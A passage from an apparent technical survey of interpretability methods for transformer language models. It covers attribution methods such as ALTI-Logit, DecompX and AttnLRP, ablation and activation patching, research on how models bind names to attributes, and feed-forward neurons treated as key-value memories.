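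Each attention term belongs to a position, whose representation can mix information from several words. *ALTI-Logit* therefore multiplies each term by each word's share of that representation, which it gets by running ALTI on the layers below, and adds up the results for each word. In the paper's example, the model reads "Once upon a" and predicts "time". The positions of "upon" and "a" add 10 and 4 to the logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the representation at "upon" and a quarter of the one at "a", so its contribution is 10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6.

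Explaining the difference between two logits, such as those for "has" and "have", is often more useful than explaining a single logit. A contribution that raises both equally doesn't change which token is more likely, and it cancels in the difference.

In tests on GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, ALTI-Logit ranked the grammatically decisive word higher than gradient and deletion methods did. Accounting for mixing helped most when this word was far from the prediction. But a match with grammar is only evidence that an explanation is plausible, since the model may use a different cue. The researchers dropped two sets of sentences because a word like "many" reveals the verb's form, just as the noun does. ALTI-Logit also doesn't split up the feed-forward networks' terms, so it can't trace them back to words.

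### Carrying vectors instead of numbers

All the methods so far reduce each token's share to a single number before moving to the next layer. Suppose "cup" contributes (1, 0) to a representation and "nurse" contributes (0, 1). Measured by vector length, each contributes half. If a head in the next layer uses only the second coordinate, everything it passes on comes from "nurse", but rollout still gives half the credit to "cup".

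DecompX avoids this by keeping the vectors. If $x_{j\leftarrow k}$ is input token $k$'s part of the representation at position $j$, the next attention layer sends

$$a_{i\leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^h\, x_{j\leftarrow k}\, W_V^h W_O^h$$

to position $i$. Each part then goes through the residual connections, the normalisations and the feed-forward network, with the factor $g(s)/s$ for each hidden unit. The last step applies the classifier, which turns the vectors into positive or negative scores for each class.

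The next table adds ALTI and DecompX to the masking test that Modarressi and colleagues ran on BERT. A larger fall in the prediction's probability is better.

| Task | Integrated gradients | ALTI | DecompX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.340 | 0.416 | 0.627 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.579 | 0.515 | 0.703 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 0.381 | 0.355 | 0.453 |
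| Hate speech | 0.445 | 0.469 | 0.612 |

ALTI does worse than integrated gradients on two of the four tasks, so its lead in the earlier table doesn't hold for every task. DecompX does best on all four. When BERT was given only the 10% of words that DecompX ranked highest, its accuracy on film reviews fell by 2.6 points, compared with 7.3 for the next-best vector-based method and 15.6 for the best gradient method.

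Part of this advantage probably comes from DecompX's signed scores. DecompX ranks words by how much they support the prediction, while the competing scores ignore direction and can put words that oppose it near the top. Masking an opposing word raises the probability and lowers the method's score. Removing the classifier from DecompX, which also removes the signs, hurt its results more than removing the feed-forward networks did. A fairer comparison would use a signed version of integrated gradients. But even without the classifier, the feed-forward networks or the biases, DecompX beat GlobEnc on film reviews, so keeping the vectors helps.

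Keeping a separate vector for every pair of tokens takes a lot of computing resources, and Modarressi and colleagues didn't have enough to test even GPT-2. DePass also divides representations into a part for each token, but Hong and colleagues ran it on much larger Llama models.

### Passing relevance backwards

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) works in the opposite direction. It starts with the logit and divides it among the inputs of the last component, then among the inputs of the component before, until it reaches the words. For a linear layer with $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added:

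$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

In practice, a small constant keeps the denominator away from zero. Activation functions pass relevance on unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes how other researchers extended the method to transformers by holding the attention weights and normalisation divisors fixed.

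DecompX makes the same simplifications. Passing relevance unchanged through an activation function and then dividing it in proportion to the inputs is also equivalent to multiplying by $g(s)/s$. In a model with plain feed-forward networks, LRP and DecompX should therefore give each word the same score, apart from how they treat biases. LRP needs only one backward pass, because it traces a single logit back instead of carrying a vector for every word forwards.

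A method that holds the attention weights fixed misses how tokens influence where a head attends. When an induction head continues "The nurse put down the cup. The nurse" with "put", such a method attributes most of the prediction to the earlier "put" and doesn't capture the role of either "nurse" in directing the head there.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, removes this restriction. Where the model multiplies two quantities, such as an attention weight and a value vector, each gets half of the product's relevance. The attention weight's half then goes back through the softmax to the queries and keys, and on to the tokens that determined where the head attended. The same rule can handle gated feed-forward networks. In the earlier example, where "nurse" supplies the gate and "cup" the other factor, each word gets 2.64, as with Shapley values.

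An equal split is still a convention. The softmax step also doesn't preserve the total, so the scores no longer sum exactly to the logit. Deleting a word and measuring how the prediction changes is a separate check, and its results can disagree with the scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about this disagreement.

### Use on current models

The faithfulness figures in the tables all come from BERT, so they are weak evidence of how the methods rank on a model like Qwen3-8B. Newer work has mostly made the methods easier to run. Liang and colleagues derived ALTI for causal models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Arras and colleagues adapted ALTI-Logit to grouped-query attention and RMSNorm so that it runs on Llama 3. ALTI-Logit needs a second, custom forward pass, which someone has to derive for each new model design.

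LRP and AttnLRP are simpler to apply. Arras and colleagues showed that both amount to multiplying the input by a gradient, with a few changes to how the software computes that gradient. This takes about one forward and one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form on forecasting models. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead applies LRP's rules to the record of operations that the software already keeps for computing gradients, so nobody has to rewrite the rules for each model. Researchers have also extended relevance propagation to state space models, which keep a running memory and, like most layers of Qwen3.5, have no ordinary attention map for rollout to use.

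Some work saves computation by explaining a small model instead. In *FRUGALPROMPT*, Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025) scored the words of a prompt with GlobEnc and DecompX on a BERT model with 110 million parameters, then gave only the highest-scoring words to Llama 3 8B. Keeping half of the words reduced classification accuracy from 0.949 to 0.921 with GlobEnc and to 0.868 with DecompX. In mathematical reasoning, the success rate fell from 0.786 to 0.146 with GlobEnc and to 0.265 with DecompX. DecompX was more faithful to BERT but did worse on classification and better on mathematics, so faithfulness to a small model does little to predict which words a large one needs.

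### Choosing a method

| Aim | Method | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explain a predicted word in a causal model | AttnLRP, on the difference between two logits | The equal split of products is a convention |
| See which layers and heads add to a predicted word | ALTI-Logit | Doesn't trace the feed-forward networks' terms |
| See which words are in a representation in a BERT-type model | ALTI | No signs, no feed-forward network |
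| Get the actual vector that each word contributes | DecompX for BERT, DePass for Llama | Memory grows with the square of the text's length |
| Get a quick first look at a bidirectional model | Rollout | Ignores the value vectors |

ALTI does better than GlobEnc with similar compute, so there is little reason to use GlobEnc now, and there is no reason to use plain rollout on a causal model. The table puts AttnLRP first because of its rules and low compute more than because of independent tests. According to Arras and colleagues, ALTI-Logit, LRP and AttnLRP each came out best in the paper that introduced it, and nobody had compared ALTI-Logit with the other two before 2025. Anyone who relies on one of these methods for a new model should first delete the top-ranked words in a few dozen prompts and check that the prediction changes more than it does after deleting random words.

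## Testing a reading by changing internal states: how names are linked to attributes

Changing a model's internal states can help show which part of the network used a word and for what, whereas deleting the word from the prompt can show only that it mattered. Such changes have revealed a good deal about *binding*, the linking of items that belong together in a text. After "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model can answer "Who loves pie?" only if its representations link "pie" to "Ann" rather than "Pete", because its training data contains nothing about what these two people like.

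### Removing, blocking and swapping

*Ablation* removes a component, usually an attention head, by overwriting its output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over many texts, and resample ablation with the head's output on another text.

*Attention knockout* cuts the connection between two positions by setting their attention weight to 0 in every head of the chosen layers, using the same masking that blocks later positions in a causal model. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, lists of objects in boxes and asked questions such as "Which box is the medicine in?" When they stopped the last position from reading the queried word in layers 11 to 16, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. Blocking only the token after the queried word lowered accuracy by one percentage point, but blocking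 both lowered it to 8%. Some of the information had evidently moved to the next token, where the last position could still read it.

An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, uses two texts. Researchers run the model on the second text and store the vector at one position and layer. They then run it on the first text, replace the vector at the matching position with the stored one, and let the later layers continue. Suppose the right answer is "Ann" in the first text and "Tim" in the second. If the patched run produces "Tim", the vector may already have contained the answer. If it produces "Pete", which is wrong for both texts, the vector probably contained something like "the first person mentioned", which the later layers applied to the first text. Researchers can design the texts so that each hypothesis about the vector predicts a different word.

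| Procedure | What a changed prediction shows | Why an unchanged prediction proves little |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation | The prediction depends on the component's output | Other components may have compensated |
| Knockout | Information passes directly between the two positions in these layers | The information may reach its destination through other positions |
| Interchange intervention | The vector carries something that differs between the texts and that later layers use | The information may have an effect only together with a vector elsewhere |

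### Unfamiliar states and self-repair

Zero ablation can push the model into unfamiliar states, and it can also make a helpful head look harmful. Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports this for a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. In this model's design, only the final normalisation can react to a change in that layer's heads, yet zeroing the head sometimes raised the logit of the correct next token, even where the head had been adding to that logit.

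Removing a head's output usually makes the final vector shorter, so normalisation divides it by a smaller number and everything else in it grows. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the divisor before and after the ablation, and let $D$ be the head's *direct effect*, the amount it adds to the logit itself. If the replacement adds nothing, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} \;-\; \frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

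With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the first term is 0.30 and the second is 0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, so the ablation understates the head's direct effect by more than half. With a ratio of 1.04, the logit rises by 0.08.

Kadem and Zheng point out that mean ablation makes unusual states less likely, but it doesn't solve this problem. For another head in the same layer, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Zero ablation shrank the divisor for all of these tokens, mean ablation for 98.75% and resample ablation for 90.66%.

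Researchers call compensation by later components *self-repair*. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model of the same type as DeepMind's Chinchilla, using prompts about facts such as which sport an athlete plays. They compared each layer's direct effect with its *total effect*, the change in the logit when they replaced the layer's output and let all later layers react. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. Without self-repair, it should be at least as large, because later layers also lose an input they might need. In one example, when they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 added more to the answer's logit than before, and some feed-forward networks that had been lowering this logit lowered it less.

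Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single heads too, in several model families and on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The repair was incomplete on average, and it varied so much between tokens that no fixed correction would work. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction. Changes in the normalisation divisor may explain about 30% of the self-repair.

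*Backup heads* take over a job when the heads that normally do it are missing. Rushing and Nanda credit their discovery to Wang and colleagues, who saw them in a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads can do the same job, both seem unimportant when researchers remove only one at a time. Researchers should therefore check a head's direct effect and try removing it together with similar heads before calling it idle.

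Interchange interventions on a position's whole representation partly avoid this problem because they replace everything that earlier heads, including backup heads, have written there. But later layers can still read the original information from other positions.

### Binding IDs

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied binding in the Pythia and first-generation Llama models, mostly in the Llama model with 30 billion parameters. In their main task, the model is given a text stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and must then name Bob's city. The model has to recall from training that Thailand's capital is Bangkok, but only the text links Bob to Thailand.

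Their hypothesis is that the model gives each pair a *binding ID*, which it adds to both representations. For pair $k$, with name $e_k$ and country $a_k$, the two representations are

$$f_E(e_k) + b_E(k) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_A(a_k) + b_A(k)$$

where $f$ stands for the word and $b$ for the ID. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose ID matches Bob's.

In one test, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the representation of the first country in a text about Alice and Bob with that of the first country in a text about other people. They replaced it in all layers at once and kept the rest of the stored context fixed. The model then linked Alice to the new country and still answered correctly about Bob. Since the replacement came from a text that didn't mention Alice, the link can't depend on the country's representation encoding her name.

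To swap the IDs without swapping the words, they averaged the difference between the representations of the second and first countries over 500 samples. Averaging cancels out the words and leaves the difference between the two IDs. They added this difference to the first country's representation and subtracted it from the second's, and did the same for the names. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that the original text supports, counting only the candidate answers and correcting for a bias towards some of them.

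| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same length to both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The fourth row is the most convincing because the two changes cancel, as the hypothesis predicts. If they had simply damaged the representations, making both should have been worse than making one. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) adds a useful precaution to this kind of test by estimating the ID vectors from one half of the names and testing them on the other half.

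IDs from one task also work in another. Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs from texts with three people and countries, which reduced accuracy to chance (0.33). They then inserted IDs from other tasks. Accuracy rose to 0.80 with IDs from texts about people's favourite foods and to 0.71 with IDs from texts about coloured shapes, compared with 0.88 for IDs from the original task.

But models don't always use binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13B, a fine-tuned Llama model, multiple-choice questions with options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". They replaced only the vectors at the end of each option with those from a text with the labels exchanged. The tokens at those positions were the same in both texts, so under the binding ID hypothesis nothing should have changed, but the model almost always switched labels. The vectors at the end of each option must already have contained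 the label itself.

### Lookbacks

These experiments show that a binding ID matters, but they don't show how the model uses it to retrieve an answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the retrieval step by step, mostly in Llama-3-70B. In its stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds.

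Prakash and colleagues describe the retrieval as a *lookback*, in which the model copies the same piece of information to two places. One copy, the *address*, sits at an earlier token alongside the *payload*, the content the model may need later. The other copy, the *pointer*, reaches the later position that needs the payload. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. The two match, so the head attends to the earlier token and copies the payload to the later position. An induction head also matches a query with information at an earlier token, but according to them that information exists in only one place, while a lookback needs two copies.

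The model uses two lookbacks in a row to answer the question. The first takes the character and the container and retrieves the drink's position in the order, for example "second drink". The second uses this position to retrieve the word for that drink.

To separate the order from the word, Prakash and colleagues paired two stories. In the first, Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee. In the second, Carla goes first and pours tea. Both end with the same question about Carla's drink, so the right answers are "coffee" and "tea". They then copied the vector at the last position from the second story into the first:

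- From layer 34 to layer 52, the swap made the model answer "beer". This is wrong for both stories, but it is the first drink in the first story, so the vector must have carried the order.
- After layer 56, the swap made it answer "tea", so by then the vector contained the word itself.

The second lookback must therefore happen between layers 52 and 56. The researchers used 80 story pairs that the model answered correctly without intervention, and the expected change after layer 56 occurred in all 80. They got the same pattern when they swapped only a selected part of the vector.

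Another experiment shows how a null result can mislead. In some stories, a sentence states whether one character can see the other. Changing this sentence's vectors altered the answer up to layer 23, and changing the vectors of the question and answer tokens altered it after layer 31. Between these layers, only changing both sets of vectors together altered the answer, probably because changing one set alone leaves the pointer and the address mismatched.

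Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs may also represent order, since an ID that means "second" would work in any text. They also found that the model's answers barely changed when they altered the position information in the attention calculation so that two names traded places. This result is compatible with IDs that represent order, because the change moved the tokens without changing their representations, so a name that the model had already marked as "second" kept its mark.

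### Three pointers to the same answer

With two or three pairs, order is enough to explain the model's answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of up to 20 and found that it no longer is. They propose that the last position can carry three kinds of pointer. For the question "Who loves pie?" after "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", these are:

- *Positional*: the pointer means "second statement", and the model retrieves the name from that statement.
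- *Lexical*: the pointer is the queried word, "pie", and the model retrieves a name that carries the mark "pie".
- *Reflexive*: the pointer comes from "Ann" and matches only "Ann".

The lexical mechanism can't work for this question because the model processes "Ann" before "pie", so the representation of "Ann" can't carry that mark. The mechanism can work for "What does Ann love?", where the answer comes after the queried word. The reflexive mechanism avoids the ordering problem by storing a pointer to "Ann" at the position of "pie" in the statement. When the model processes "pie" in the question, it retrieves this pointer from the earlier "pie" and passes it to the last position.

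In an ordinary text, all three pointers lead to "Ann". To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues made pairs of texts with the same words in different combinations. A pair for our question could look like this:

- First text: "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie, Tim loves tea, Joe loves ale. Who loves ale?"
- Second text: "Tim loves pie, Pete loves tea, Ann loves jam, Joe loves ale. Who loves pie?"

They copy the last position's vector from the second run into the first, and the answer shows which pointer the model followed.

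| What the copied vector contributes | Answer in the first text |
| --- | --- |
| Positional pointer ("first statement") | Pete |
| Lexical pointer ("pie") | Ann |
| Reflexive pointer (to "Tim") | Tim |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Joe |

The answer "Tim" is ambiguous because the vector might already contain the finished answer instead of a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with second texts whose answer doesn't occur in the first. If the vector held a finished answer, the model should still produce it. In gemma-2-2b-it, the model didn't produce that answer when they swapped the vector at the last layer before retrieval, but it did when they swapped it one layer later. The earlier vector must have held a pointer, which had nothing to match in the first text.

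### Results with 20 groups

The tests covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters: three versions of Gemma 2, four of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama 3.1. All nine did two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians. Only gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-7B did all ten tasks, which also included laboratory experiments, sports events and Python dictionaries. In nine of the tasks, each group had three items, such as a person, a style of music and an instrument.

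In gemma-2-2b-it, the information for retrieving the answer gathers at the last position in layers 16 to 18. When the vector there was swapped in texts with 20 groups, the model nearly always followed the positional pointer if it pointed to the first or last group, but only about 20% of the time if it pointed to the middle of the list.

In these middle groups, the model relies more on the other two mechanisms. It uses mostly the reflexive mechanism when the answer comes first in its group, mostly the lexical one when it comes last, and both when it is in the middle. The positional mechanism gets weaker in the middle groups as the number of groups increases from 3 to 20. Padding the shorter lists with filler text to the length of the longest made little difference, so the cause is the number of groups, not the length of the text.

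The 20% figure understates how much the model uses order, because it counts only answers from exactly the right group, and many of the other answers came from nearby groups. The positional pointer is therefore imprecise in the middle of a list, where it might indicate somewhere around the ninth statement rather than exactly the ninth.

### What the 95% agreement measures

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts a score for each group $i$:

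$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers lead to. The first term is a bell curve centered on $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the position in the list. Each of the other two terms adds to the score of a single group. With 20 groups, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers.

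To fit and test the formula, they made 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, and averaged the model's probabilities over the 20 candidate answers for each combination. They used 70% of the combinations to fit the formula and half of the rest for the final test. The reported agreement is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, calculated with base-2 logarithms so that it runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical distributions).

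An agreement of 0.95 doesn't mean the formula predicts 95% of the answers. For example, if the model gives two candidates probabilities of 75% and 25%, and the formula gives them 50% each, the agreement is 0.95. The table shows the results for gemma-2-2b-it on the task about musicians.

| Formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
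| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Only the exact position | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for all 20 groups | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

In the bottom row, a formula with no information about the text scores about 0.5, so a score of 0.7 is less impressive than it seems. Still, the improvement from an average of 0.44 for the exact position to 0.95 for all three mechanisms is large. The full formula scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on other combinations of model and task, with gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-7B.

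The averaging makes the fit easier because it removes differences between individual texts. The data also come only from patched runs in which the three pointers disagree. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional pointer agree with the lexical or reflexive one, the model consistently chose the group they shared. The formula therefore describes how the model resolves conflicts that rarely occur in normal text.

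### What an attention map would have shown

The experiments on gemma-2-2b-it suggest what its attention maps should look like for a question such as "Who loves pie?". The layer numbers come from the tests with boxes.

1. In layers 8 to 12, the question's "pie" reads the earlier "pie". Blocking this connection, together with the one to the token after the earlier "pie", lowered accuracy to 6%.
2. In layers 11 to 16, the last position reads the question's "pie".
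3. Right after layer 18, the last position reads "Ann". With this connection blocked, the model could no longer follow a reflexive pointer.

Heads that carry out these steps should produce bright cells in the maps. A reader could see that the model attends to "Ann" just before it answers, and correctly conclude that the answer comes from there. But no map could show why the head attends to "Ann", since the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers would all make the same cell bright. In the first step, the head retrieves a pointer to a third word, but a reader could mistake this for simply matching identical words. A contribution map has the same limits, as it measures what a position sends but not why the head attends to it.

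An attention score hides the reason because it is a single number. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split it into parts. They collected queries and keys from Llama 3.1 8B on texts with nine objects in boxes. To isolate order, they compared how queries vary together with the keys of boxes in the right place and with those of other boxes. The difference between the two reveals which directions of the query carry order. A similar comparison finds the directions for the queried word. The attention score for source token $j$ is then an exact sum:

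$$s_j = \frac{q_{\text{order}}\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} + \frac{q_{\text{word}}\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} + \frac{q_{\text{rest}}\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Order usually takes up only two or three directions, and the queried word nine or ten. To test this, Lee and colleagues swapped these parts of the keys between the correct box and another one. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had almost no effect.

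In one head, the order part favoured one wrong box and the word part favoured another. These errors are easy to miss in an attention map because the softmax can shrink them to almost nothing. However, the split leaves part of the score unexplained. Lee and colleagues also remove order first, so if the two sets of directions overlap, the shared part counts as order. The method finds only features that researchers already know to look for.

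### From templates to ordinary text

Almost all of this evidence comes from short template sentences in which every item occurs once and nothing changes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried 12 phrasings for two of the tasks and got the same results. They also put filler sentences that mention no people or objects between the groups. The pattern held at first, but as they added more filler, the lexical mechanism became weaker and the positional one less precise. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

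Their main experiments also swap the whole vector at the last position, which contains much more than three pointers. The swap shows which answer the model gives, but not where in the vector each pointer is stored. Lee and colleagues' method gives some information about where the pointers for order and the queried word are stored, but they didn't look for a reflexive pointer.

Some studies have begun to test texts with more complicated links. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), an item can have several relations, such as where a table was made. The study finds that models index attributes by both the item and the relation, and that changing this index inside a model changes its answers. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) covers changes over time, such as swapping the contents of two boxes. It proposes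 that the model updates the link for the box in the question when it needs the answer, instead of rewriting its record of all the boxes after the swap. Text about labelled boxes is still very different from a news article or a conversation, although the study describes its setting as natural language.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) also found that models retrieve links when asked instead of keeping them ready. In texts about two objects and their colours, a decoder applied to one object's representation recovered that object's colours only slightly better than the other's, by 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model. This advantage disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. Failing to decode a link at a late position is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost it, because the model may still be able to retrieve it from the original sentence.

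*Slot Machines* (2026) found that a single position can represent several items, most reliably the current one and the one before it. Newer frontier models succeed at a task that should be hard with this arrangement, so the study suggests that they may have developed better ways to bind names to attributes.

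## What the feed-forward network computes from the mixed representation

To continue "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a model has to supply the city from its own parameters, because it isn't in the text. Attention can combine "Space" and "Needle" in one vector, but some component still has to add the link to Seattle. Most of a layer's parameters are in the feed-forward network.

### Hidden units as keys and values

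Without its biases, the plain feed-forward network is a sum over hidden units:

$$\text{FFN}(z) = \sum_u g(z\cdot k_u)\, v_u$$

The vector $k_u$ holds the input weights of unit $u$, and $v_u$ is the unit's row of $W_2$. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) call $k_u$ a key and $v_u$ a value, though these are separate from the keys and values of attention heads. They propose that a key matches a pattern in the text so far, and that its value raises the scores of words likely to come next.

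They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 hidden units per layer. They cut each training sentence into all its beginnings ("The", "The cup", "The cup was") and computed how strongly each beginning activated a given unit. For 160 units, ten per layer, graduate students read the 25 beginnings with the highest activations and described any pattern that occurred in at least three of them.

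| Layer | Pattern | A beginning that activates the unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ends with "substitutes" | "Two weeks later, he came off the substitutes" |
| 6 | Military, ends with "base" or "bases" | "Aircraft from all four carriers attacked the Australian base" |
| 13 | Ends with a time range | "Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until" |
| 16 | Television shows | "Time shifting viewing added 57 percent to the episode's" |

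The students found at least one pattern for every unit, and 3.6 per unit on average. Patterns based on surface form, such as a shared last word, were more common in layers 1 to 9, and patterns based on meaning were more common in layers 10 to 16. A second test, which needed no human judgement, supported this result. Deleting the last word of a beginning changed the activation less in the upper layers, so units there depend less on the exact last word.

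The evidence for the values is weaker. Geva and colleagues checked whether the word each value vector promotes most matched the word that came next in the unit's top example. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 agreement rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a word chosen at random from the vocabulary. That baseline is too easy to beat because some words are far more common than others. If "the" came next in 5% of the examples, a vector that always promoted "the" would match more often than 3.5% of the time. A fairer baseline would pair each unit's value vector with another unit's top example.

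A single unit also rarely explains what the network adds. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the word the network's whole output promoted most was not the top word of any unit. Suppose one unit adds 3 to the score of "tea" and 2 to "cup", and another adds 3 to "hot" and 2 to "cup". Together they add 4 to "cup" and only 3 to each of the other two words, so "cup" becomes the top word even though it was not the top word of either unit.

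### Output vectors as promoted words

The model scores each word by a dot product with its learned vector $e_w$, so one can calculate what a single unit does to those scores. If a unit has activation $m$ and output vector $v$, adding $mv$ to a representation $x$ gives

$$p(w) \propto e^{\,e_w\cdot x}\; e^{\,m\,(e_w\cdot v)}$$

With an activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.5, the unit multiplies the word's probability by about 2.7 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The dot product doesn't depend on the text, so ranking the vocabulary by it gives a fixed list of words that the unit promotes. This calculation leaves out the final normalisation.

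In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues asked students to look for common themes in the top 30 words of such lists. One list from GPT-2 included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". They also included lists made from random vectors as a control, which the earlier study lacked. The table shows the share of words that fitted a theme, excluding themes of punctuation and very common words.

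| Source of the list | GPT-2 (%) | Wikipedia model (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output vectors of single units | 36.7 | 55.1 |
| Random vectors | 16.0 | 22.7 |
| Output of the whole network | 11.8 | 19.7 |

People find themes even in random lists, so the 36.7% and 55.1% overstate how much meaning the vectors carry. Real and random vectors differ more clearly in the kind of theme people found. In GPT-2, 24.9% of the words from real vectors fitted a theme based on meaning, compared with 4% of the words from random ones. The bottom row shows that the summed output is much harder to interpret than its parts, which is why it helps to split the output into units.

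Geva and colleagues also found that the network changes predictions mostly by promoting words. They looked at the ten units with the largest contributions in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2. When the network moved the eventual answer into first place, these units raised that word's score by 1.3 on average. Even when the network pushed a leading word far down the ranking, the units raised its score by 0.1, and the word fell because other words gained more.

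Increasing the weight of just ten output vectors made GPT-2's text almost 50% less toxic, which supports the labels. But the lists rest on the assumption that a layer's vectors are in the same space as the final representation, which is doubtful for early layers. The output of early layers may mainly affect later layers and have no direct effect on the next word.

A GELU or ReLU unit has a positive activation or one close to zero, so it promotes the words at the top of its list. Llama and Qwen use SwiGLU units, which multiply two numbers, and the product can be large and negative. The same unit can therefore promote "tea" in one text and suppress it in another, so a reader has to check the sign of its activation as well as both ends of its list.

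### Labels taken from the top examples

Each label is based on 25 examples, a tiny sample of the cases in which the unit is active. The Wikipedia collection has more than 100 million tokens, so if a typical text activates 10% of the units, the average unit is active at more than ten million tokens. A unit labelled "military bases" could respond more weakly to something else in most of these cases.

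Each unit responds to 3.6 patterns on average, so some units likely respond to unrelated patterns. A unit's patterns can be related, such as military texts and texts that end in "base", but they don't have to be. When a unit responds to two unrelated patterns, its activation alone doesn't show which one is present.

A wider sample of examples helps to check a unit's label, as it does with the names of attention heads. Another test is to have someone who hasn't seen the activations use the label to predict which new texts will activate the unit. Geva and colleagues didn't run such a test in their 2020 study, and only one person annotated each unit.

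### Units that respond to the surrounding text

Some units respond to the general character of a text rather than its last few words. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, traced how this information reaches them in GPT-2 small. Six of the twelve heads in its first layer spread their attention widely over the preceding text, with somewhat more on nearby tokens. For these heads, the attention weight of the token $t_i$ at position $i$ is approximately

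$$\alpha_i \approx \frac{\text{pos}_i\; c(t_i)}{\sum_j \text{pos}_j\; c(t_j)}$$

where $\text{pos}_i$ depends on the position and $c(t_i)$ on the token. The denominator averages over hundreds of tokens, so it changes little from one ordinary text to another. Gibson measured it once, on a single "calibration text", and then treated it as a constant.

With a fixed denominator, every token in the vocabulary has a fixed effect $r_u(t)$ on each hidden unit $u$, which one can compute from the model's weights. The six heads together then add approximately

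$$\sum_i \text{pos}_i\; r_u(t_i)$$

to the unit's input. This is a weighted average over the text that ignores word order, apart from giving closer tokens more weight.

For example, unit 704 distinguishes British and other Commonwealth English from American English. The tokens that raise its input most include "colour", "favour", "centre", "whilst" and "BBC". Those that lower it most include "color", "Center", "Texas", "mom" and "gotten". The unit wasn't active on the calibration text, so Gibson found it from the weights rather than from examples. Other units respond to astronomy, religious texts and computer code.

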